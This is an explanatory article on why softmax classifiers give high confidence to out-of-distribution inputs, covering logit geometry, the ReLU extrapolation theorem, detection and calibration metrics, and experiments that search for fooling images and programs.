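# Softmax overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs, and the alternatives to normalised class probabilities

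## What does a softmax classifier output, and what is an unfamiliar input?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most neural-network classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, so 0.98 for "dog" seems to mean that a photograph almost certainly shows a dog. If the photograph shows a lorry but every class on the list is an animal, the numbers still add up to one, and the largest can be close to one. Researchers call such a high score overconfidence on an out-of-distribution input. Some remedies correct the softmax output, and others replace it with scores that need not add up to one.

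### From raw scores to probabilities

For K classes, the last layer of the network produces K real numbers, the logits, which can be negative or positive and of any size. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and toad, and the logits are (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the outputs are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of (12, 11, 10) give the same outputs, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Scaling the logits does change the outputs. For example, doubling the original logits to (4, 2, 0) gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

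The probability simplex is the set of all lists of K non-negative numbers that add to one. With three classes it is a triangle. Each corner represents complete certainty in one class, and the centre is the even split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Softmax outputs always lie strictly inside the triangle because exponentials are never zero. The known classes share the whole total, and no corner represents "something else". Many studies use the largest output, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a confidence score. It is 0.665 in the example and can never fall below 1/K.

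Ludwig Boltzmann used the softmax formula in 1868, long before neural networks, to calculate the probability of each possible state of a physical system, with low-energy states the most probable. With two classes, the formula reduces to the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), so softmax extends logistic regression from two outcomes to many. John Bridle named it in two 1989 conference papers, published in 1990. He wanted to treat network outputs as probabilities of alternatives, and chose the name because the function is a smooth version of picking the maximum.

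These networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one training example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a toad. Cho (2025), in *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax*, points out that the resulting training signal is simple. The correct class's logit gets an upward push equal to one minus its probability, and every other logit gets a downward push equal to its own probability. If the animal is a cat, the pushes are +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. They move the output towards the "cat" corner and shrink as it gets closer.

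Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the true class probabilities for each input. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate this standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, but they also observe that, in practice, a large network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training distribution, so the softmax outputs there depend on how the network extrapolates, which can produce high confidence far from any training example.

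### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. More precisely, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. A photograph of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.

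A source can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where the classes are new, or covariate shift, where the classes are the same but look different, as when a dog appears in a sketch or a blurred photograph. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), most detection researchers count only semantic shift as out-of-distribution and expect a good classifier to still label the blurred dog as a dog. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors also include changes of style, context or domain. Yang and colleagues accept this wider meaning for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps decline to classify any scan unlike those it was trained on.

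Models such as CLIP make the definition even harder to apply, because they learn from such a wide range of captioned images that hardly anything is plainly outside their training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an OOD input for these models as one that belongs to none of the class names the user has supplied. Changing the list of names can then change whether a photograph is OOD.

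Benchmarks also divide OOD inputs into near OOD, which resembles the training data, and far OOD, which does not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put two other collections of everyday objects, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. They based this split on image content. For ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them, they instead grouped datasets by how hard their images were for existing detectors to flag as OOD. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet by construction. The labels also vary between papers. iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, is far OOD for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 and near OOD in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025).

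Some evidence suggests that the ImageNet grouping reflects more than detector scores. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss, which is roughly how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the network's weights. On ImageNet-1K, their measure of total curvature was about 26,800 for familiar images, 46,500 for near OOD images and 61,300 for far OOD images.

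### Three tasks that are easily confused

OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Researchers usually test it by giving a classifier trained on one dataset a mix of images from that dataset and from others that share no classes with it.

Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject new ones. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the standard set-up, in which a classifier is trained on K of a dataset's N classes and tested on all N. The unknown images therefore come from the same dataset as the known ones and have a similar style and resolution.

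In failure prediction, or misclassification detection, every input belongs to one of the classifier's known classes, and the task is to predict whether the classifier labelled it correctly.

Researchers disagree about how different open-set recognition and OOD detection are. Yang and colleagues regard them as the same problem, except that the two fields use different benchmarks and open-set work discourages extra training data. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, propose assigning semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection, but they found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. The separation is also fading. Miyai and colleagues found no open-set papers using vision-language models at the leading conferences and journals they checked up to June 2024, and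 report that open-set tests now serve as hard cases of OOD detection.

Failure prediction is a different task from OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) posed the two problems together in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and used MSP for both, which may have encouraged people to treat them as one. But improving one can worsen the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at separating CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on CIFAR-100. This comparison covers only one pair of networks and a very easy kind of OOD input, but it is enough to show that a claim of "better uncertainty"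 is uninformative unless it specifies the task.

### Two sources of uncertainty

An output near the centre of the simplex can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Before a coin toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and more study will not change that. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

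In classification, aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlapping classes. Some blurred photographs could equally well show a cat or a dog, and collecting more photographs like them would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having few or no training examples similar to the input, as with an OOD input. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what is held fixed, such as the set of measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added.

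You cannot tell from a single softmax output which kind of uncertainty is present. A common summary of the output is normalised entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ divided by log K, which runs from 0 at a corner of the simplex to 1 at the centre; the cat, dog and toad example scores 0.76. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) reports an experiment that moves an input from a point where the classes overlap to a region with no data. Normalised entropy was about 0.99 at both ends, while the reference value for class overlap fell from 0.994 to 0. The model was of a type whose logits settle to constants away from the data, so its output was at least uncertain there, whereas many networks give confident outputs in such regions.

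Several networks trained separately on the same task provide more information than a single network. *JUCAL* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, every network assigns equal probability to all classes, which suggests that the classes overlap. In the other, each network is certain of one class, but the networks are split evenly between the classes, which suggests a lack of knowledge. The average output is uniform in both cases, so only the spread between networks distinguishes them.

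*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse for the many concepts researchers have used it to describe. For example, they have used "epistemic uncertainty" for quantities based on density, on information and on variance, which need not agree. The two terms are still useful for naming a cause of uncertainty, but a number labelled with either term needs its own definition to be interpretable.

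### Measuring detection and calibration

A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three familiar photographs have MSPs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD photographs have 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar photograph has the higher MSP in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

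FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. This definition, which *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* also uses, treats in-distribution inputs as "positive", so a false positive is an OOD input accepted as a member of a known class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95, taken literally, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

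The two versions can be far apart. Imagine 100 familiar and 100 OOD photographs with these scores:

| Score | Familiar | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 35 | 5 |
| Below 0.7 | 5 | 90 |

If familiar inputs are the positive class, the threshold is 0.7 and the detector accepts ten OOD photographs, so FPR95 is 10%. If OOD inputs are the positive class, the threshold is 0.9 and the detector rejects 40 familiar photographs, so FPR95 is 40%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score does not change AUROC.

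Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions in five equal bins, of which two are empty:

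| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104, against 0 for perfect calibration. This value depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, and values on a boundary going to the lower bin, the same nine predictions give about 0.176. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. A low ECE also does not imply that a classifier is useful. In Pavlovic's example, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero on data that are 70% cats.

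A more basic limitation is that calibration in this sense does not cover unfamiliar inputs. It compares a classifier's answers with correct labels, and a photograph of a lorry has no correct label among cat, dog and toad. Guo and colleagues also assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on these animals and still label the lorry as one of them with a confidence of 0.99.

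## Why can softmax be nearly certain about an input unlike its training data?

When a classifier for cats, dogs and toads labels a lorry "dog" with probability 0.99, normalisation is only part of the reason. It makes the three probabilities sum to one, but three equal logits would give each class 1/3. A high score also needs one logit to be well above the others. If the other K − 1 logits are equal, a top probability of p requires a gap of log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.99, the gap is 5.3 with three classes and 11.5 with a thousand. A full explanation must therefore cover why a network produces such a gap for an unfamiliar input and why the output contains no sign that the input is unfamiliar.

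### Softmax discards the common level of the logits

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, as the logits (12, 11, 10) showed earlier. This still holds if the constant is a number c(x) that differs from one input to the next:

exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zₖ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so the loss does not change either. For example, logits of (8, 4, 4) and (−8, −12, −12) differ by 16 in every position. Softmax gives the same output for both, with a top probability of 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁴) = 0.965, even though the first list would naturally be read as "all three classes fit, and one fits best" and the second as "nothing fits, and one class is the least bad". The logarithm of the summed exponentials differs, at 8.04 and −7.96. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution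 Detection for Graphs* (2025) includes a short proof that adding c to every logit changes this quantity by exactly c.

Training cannot separate the two lists either. Kim (2026) shows in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that the pushes cross-entropy gives the logits always add up to zero. For the cat with logits (2, 1, 0), they were +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. The pushes can therefore change the gaps between the logits but cannot raise or lower all of them together.

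*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026), a paper about a model that can choose "no option fits", points out that if a system accepts an input only when its largest logit exceeds a threshold, the decision depends on a quantity that the loss never constrains. Adding the same c(x) to every logit can reverse the decision without changing any prediction, loss or gradient. A list of four good options and a list of four bad ones could therefore have logits that differ only by a constant. The level of the logits may still be informative in a trained network, but Marín argues that this would be a by-product of training, not something the loss requires.

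The average logit does move in practice. In a language model, each logit is the product of a word's output vector and the model's final hidden state, so the average logit is the average output vector times that state. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, attribute the drift of the average output vector to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately. Updates that sum to zero across the output vectors before this rescaling may not sum to zero afterwards. To correct the drift, the researchers subtract the average output vector from every output vector after each training step, which does not change the probabilities, loss or gradients.

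They do this because computers store numbers with limited precision. In an example they repeat from earlier work, one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, which gives a top probability of 0.142. If rounding turns 128.5 into 128, the probability falls to 0.091. Some language-model developers instead add a penalty called z-loss, λ(log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − c)², where c is now a fixed target. Kim shows that this penalty, unlike cross-entropy, produces a gradient along the common shift. So the level can be trained, but z-loss pulls it towards a target only on the training data and does not determine its value on an input such as a lorry.

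### The probabilities are conditional on the known classes

A softmax output estimates the probability of each class given the input, assuming that the input belongs to one of the listed classes. This assumption can produce extreme confidence even when the classifier makes no error.

Suppose two classes are equally common and each produces a single number x. Values from one class follow a normal distribution centred at −1 with variance 1, and values from the other follow the same distribution centred at +1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the +1 class is

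p(+1 | x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / (exp(−(x − 1)²/2) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

A softmax classifier with logits x and −x computes this exactly. The table compares its output with the density of the data, which is the average of the two bell curves.

| x | Density of the data | Probability of the +1 class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 |

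At x = 10 the density of the +1 class alone is about 10⁻¹⁸, so neither class would realistically produce such a value. The probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰) is still correct, because the −1 class is about 500 million times less likely than the +1 class to have produced it. In this example confidence rises steadily as the density falls. If the OOD inputs all lay near 10, MSP would rank nearly all of them as more familiar than the in-distribution data, and its AUROC would be close to zero.

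In the same example, if the logits were the exponents of the two bell curves, −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2, they would be −40.5 and −60.5 at x = 10. The logits x and −x are instead 10 and −10. Each exponent is 50.5 lower than the corresponding logit, which reflects how rare the input is under both curves. Softmax loses this information because it gives the same conditional probabilities for both pairs. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) describes softmax outputs as each component's share of responsibility for an input in a mixture of given components. These shares compare the components only with one another, because normalising removes the input's overall likelihood.

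In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish label uncertainty (doubt about which known class is right) from OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution). A cat-and-dog classifier may have little label uncertainty about an aeroplane that happens to have a feature separating cats from dogs. But an in-distribution photograph that contains objects from two known classes should have high label uncertainty. When they compared ImageNet photographs of this kind with images of new classes, label uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

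Knowing the density of the training data would not fully solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and therefore on where OOD inputs tend to fall. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2), so the best detector ranks inputs by x and has an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking by the true density of the familiar data rates −3 as more likely to be OOD than 2, and its AUROC works out at 0.855. Building a detector from familiar data alone therefore requires an assumption about what the unfamiliar data will be like.

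### Networks extrapolate large gaps between logits

The confident prediction at x = 10 did pick the likelier class, but a network can also be nearly certain of the wrong one. Suppose the −1 class has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. Its wider curve eventually rises above the other on the right, so the likelier class changes from +1 to −1 at about x = 11.1. Almost no training set would contain an example near that point. By x = 20 the correct probability of the −1 class is within about 10⁻¹² of one, but a network whose logits extend linearly beyond the data would be nearly certain of +1.

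Many networks do extrapolate in straight lines. A ReLU is a unit that outputs max(0, t), so it is either switched off or passes its input through unchanged. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V and the vector a change from region to region. The outermost regions extend to infinity, but the training data can lie in only a limited part of them.

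Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for softmax. Suppose that V has no two identical rows in any region, so that no two classes have logits with the same slope. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

In other words, moving away from the origin in almost any direction eventually makes the network as confident as one likes. The proof has three steps:

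1. As α grows, the point αx eventually enters a region and stays there. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it, and there are only finitely many to pass through.
2. In that final region, let k be the class whose logit rises fastest along the line. Its gap over any other class j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ), where vₖ and vⱼ are rows of V. The first term grows in proportion to α and eventually outweighs the constant. Two classes can tie for the fastest rise only for a negligible set of directions, which is why the theorem is about "almost every" input.
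3. The probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gapⱼ)), summed over the other classes. As every gap grows without limit, the sum tends to zero and the probability tends to one.

For instance, if the three logits change by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 per unit of α and the constants are zero, the top probability is 0.876 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Dividing all the logits by a fixed temperature only makes the gaps between them grow more slowly, so the top probability still approaches one. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not catch these inputs either, because the top probability is high.

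The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and with average or max pooling, as long as the activations are ReLUs or a similar piecewise linear function. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate the condition on V. A more serious limitation is that the input must be able to grow without bound, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, and many of the scaled images were no longer valid. The theorem also gives no distance at which confidence becomes high and does not cover near OOD inputs.

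The theorem can apply even when only part of the input grows. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers a network that receives a brain scan and a time, and increases only the time. Because the scan is fixed, it can be treated as part of the constant term in the first layer, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network whose remaining inputs all grow.

Softmax itself does not make this behaviour inevitable. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training example xₗ. Each term shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from that example, so far from all of them every logit is close to zero and every class gets a probability of about 1/K. They derived a distance from the training examples beyond which all the probabilities lie within ε of 1/K. With three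 classes, γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a total weight difference between classes of at most 10, this distance is about 2.4. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports that, in two-class problems, its fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while a Gaussian process, whose predictions depend on similarity to the training examples, stayed near 0.5.

### Other uncertainty measures also level off

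One might hope to avoid the problem by training several networks, or by using a different summary of their outputs. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to both. They let a single feature of the input grow, such as one measurement in a patient's record, and assumed that every logit responds to that feature in the final region, meaning that V has no zero entries there. They showed that four uncertainty measures then settle at fixed values:

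- the maximum softmax probability
- the variance of the class probabilities between networks
- the entropy of the average prediction
- the approximate mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights, which measures how much the networks disagree

The last three results cover ensembles and also dropout, which creates several versions of one network by randomly switching off units.

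Predictions can settle at a fixed value without being confident. Ulmer and Cinà prove that a single network converges to certainty under the extra condition that the growing feature has a different slope for each class. In an ensemble of five networks, however, three might become certain of "cat" and two of "dog", and the average would settle at 0.6 and 0.4. This disagreement could still help to flag the input. But the theorem rules out an uncertainty score that keeps rising as the input moves further from the training data, so a detector cannot rely on distance alone to increase the score.

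There are exceptions near decision boundaries. If a boundary runs parallel to the growing feature, that feature does not affect the choice between the two classes, and the condition on V can fail. In one two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a matrix with at least one zero entry. In another experiment, an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had less uniform regions of uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble.

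### Where the straight-line argument stops

Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested this by training small GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Of 15 networks, 14 grew roughly linearly on both sides. Each GELU unit grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, but these networks contained some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten on both sides, levelled off. The experiment shows that smoothness alone does not prevent linear growth, but it used regression networks with one input and does not prove a GELU version of the softmax theorem.

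Layer normalisation, which most large language models use, is an exception. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread, so if no connection bypasses it, later layers receive values of limited size however large the input was. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) makes this case in its title. The logits are then bounded, but they can still level off at values such as (8, 4, 4), and with three classes, a gap of 5.3 between the top logit and the other two is enough for 99% confidence.

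Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found evidence against the general picture of growing confidence. Predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs moved further from the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training set, or 1/K for each of K equally common classes. Rocha and colleagues suggest that normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs explain the difference, because distant inputs can produce features so weak that the network outputs little more than its constant terms.

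The two findings are compatible because the theorem describes the limit as one input is scaled up, while Kang and colleagues studied shifts such as those between real datasets. Scaling up the pixel values in a photograph of a dog does not produce a photograph of a lorry, so the theorem does not predict the network's confidence on the lorry, and that confidence has to be measured.

### Training keeps increasing the gaps

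The form of cross-entropy explains why large networks keep becoming more confident after they have learned to label their training data, as Guo and colleagues observed. Multiply all the logits by a positive number s. The loss for an example with correct class y and its rate of change are

L(s) = −s·z_y + log Σⱼ exp(s·zⱼ)

dL/ds = Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y

The sum in the second line is an average of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. If the correct class has the largest logit, this average is smaller than z_y, so the derivative is negative and increasing s always reduces the loss. For a cat with logits (2, 1, 0), the derivative is −0.42 at s = 1. At s = 5, the logits are (10, 5, 0), the probability of "cat" has risen from 0.665 to 0.993, and the derivative is −0.007. The derivative keeps shrinking in size as s grows, but it never reaches zero.

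Training data are separable if some setting of the network's weights gives every example's correct class the largest logit. Multiplying the last layer by a larger number then reduces the loss on every example, so no finite set of weights minimises it. Mistakes prevent this, because larger logits can increase the loss on a misclassified example. If the animal with logits (2, 1, 0) is really a dog, the derivative of the loss at s = 1 is +0.58. A network large enough to memorise its training set makes few such mistakes on it, even if the classes overlap in reality. In practice the logits stay finite because training stops or because developers penalise large weights.

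This explanation does not cover every case of overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* cites a finding that logistic regression is overconfident even when the dataset is large and the model has few parameters, a case in which memorisation is not the reason.

Large gaps between logits are easy to find in trained classifiers. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that the median top probability of a CIFAR-10 network exceeded 0.99999, and that the other nine classes together had less than one millionth of the total. This requires the largest logit to exceed each of the others by at least 13.8. High confidence on familiar images is fine if the answers are right, but the same last layer also scales up the logits of unfamiliar images. If it multiplies them by five, a lorry that would have had logits of (2, 1, 0) gets (10, 5, 0) and a confidence of 0.993. Equal logits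 remain equal after scaling, so growth in training amplifies whatever differences extrapolation has produced.

Larger logits do not clearly make a classifier worse at ranking inputs by confidence. With two classes, multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the order of the inputs, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes the order can change, though not necessarily for the worse. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports larger logits in models trained with cross-entropy, with top probabilities approaching one for both right and wrong answers. Yet softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in these models, with an AUROC of about 0.84 against 0.82 to 0.83. Logit growth therefore explains extreme confidence values better than it explains poor detection.

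### What removing normalisation would change

The simplest way to remove normalisation is to give each class its own sigmoid output, 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)). A logit of zero then always gives an output of 0.5, and adding a constant to all the logits changes both the outputs and the loss. The outputs need not add up to one, so a lorry can get a low score for every animal. Suppose the three logits change by −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6 per unit of distance. At a distance of 50 they are −5, −15 and −30. Softmax gives the top class 0.99995, while its sigmoid output is only 0.007.

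But this depends on whether the logits rise or fall as the input moves away from the training data. With the earlier slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, two of the three sigmoid outputs would eventually both be close to one. Training on known classes does not correct this. In the example with two normal distributions of equal variance, the best sigmoid output for the +1 class is still 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ), because this is the class's true frequency at x in the training data. Separate outputs allow a low total, but they do not teach the network when to produce one. On separable data, their usual loss also keeps falling as the logits grow in magnitude.

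Changing only the logits is not enough either. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual linear logits with minus the distance to a learned centre for each class. With softmax, their two-dimensional example still had unbounded regions of constant confidence. For example, if the centres are at −1 and +1, the distances are 11 and 9 at x = 10, and 1,001 and 999 at x = 1,000. The gap is 2 in both cases, so softmax gives the nearer class 0.881 however far away the input is. The table compares the largest output at x = 10 for each combination. The linear row uses the best logits for the original example, and the distance-based sigmoid is doubled so that an input at a centre scores one.

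| Logits | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in x | 0.999999998 | 0.999999998 |
| Minus the distance to the class centre | 0.881 | 0.0002 |

Only separate outputs combined with distance-based logits give a low score here. Removing normalisation preserves the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, and avoids forcing a choice among known classes, but extrapolation needs a separate fix. Even distance-based logits help only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new input from the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. Its training does not require it to learn features that distinguish a dog from a truck, so a dog may end up close to the centre of the truck class.

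## How often does this happen in trained networks?

Researchers have found images that show almost nothing but that a trained network classifies with near certainty. They have also found that networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. The first finding comes from experiments that search for inputs that get high confidence, which show whether such inputs exist. The second comes from experiments that record a network's confidence on inputs nobody selected for their scores, such as photographs from another dataset. Only the second kind of experiment measures how often high confidence occurs, and the result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose.

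### Searches for confident mistakes

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to raise a network's confidence. Their algorithm stored the best image so far for each class, made random changes to one of these images, and replaced the stored image of any class for which the new one scored higher. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced images that looked nothing like digits, yet a network trained on handwritten digits classified them with 99.99% confidence.

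A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed each pixel independently, the network's median confidence across the thousand classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although its confidence reached 99% for 45 classes. The median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds when a small second network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

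Many of these patterns contained some feature of the predicted class. The one classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the one classified as a starfish combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only has to learn what separates one class from the others, so it can assign a class a far larger region of input space than the class's examples occupy.

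The experiments also suggest that softmax could make fooling harder when classes are similar. Confidence stayed low for dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many breeds. An image that scores high for one breed probably also scores high for similar breeds, and softmax makes them share a total probability of 1. Another possible reason is that the network had seen more dogs and cats in training. The experiments did not separate the two explanations.

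In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) used a much simpler search on three ImageNet networks. It starts with a black image and repeatedly sets one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, keeping each change that raises the target class's probability. The table shows the results after 50,000 attempts for each class.

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed (median) |
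|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

For ResNet-50, 1.25% is about 630 of 50,176 pixels. The means for AlexNet and ResNet-50 are lower because the search failed for some classes. It succeeded for every class on ViT-B/16, a transformer and the newest of the three designs. But ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, so the experiment does not show how the largest image models of 2026 would respond.

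Adding fooling images to the training data as an extra class has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet network this way, and the median confidence of newly bred patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of the same training did not help. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their three networks, and their search again reached median confidences of 97% or more on all three when given three times as many attempts.

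### A classifier of self-replicating programs

People can disagree about whether a fooling image lacks the features of its class. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) chose a problem in which they knew every correct answer. They used Avida, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. There are 26⁹, or about 5.43 trillion, possible programs of nine instructions drawn from a set of 26. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them replicate, about one in 150 million.

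Gupta and Adami trained a network with two hidden layers on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators. They then tested it on 7,236 other programs, half of them replicators. It identified every replicator and mislabelled two non-replicators, an accuracy of 99.97%.

Next they ran 1,560 searches for programs that the network would classify as replicators. Half started from a single instruction repeated nine times and half from a random program. Each step changed one instruction and kept the change only if the network's confidence rose.

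| Queries to the network | Mean confidence, random starts | Mean confidence, repeated-instruction starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14% |
| 25 | 32% | 34% |
| 50 | 83% | 77% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 150 | 100% | 100% |

None of the programs the searches reached could replicate. Most of the final programs differed from the nearest real replicator in three or four of their nine instructions, and many searches ended at the same few programs. The network had apparently learned roughly which instructions belong in which positions, but not the exact combinations that let a program replicate.

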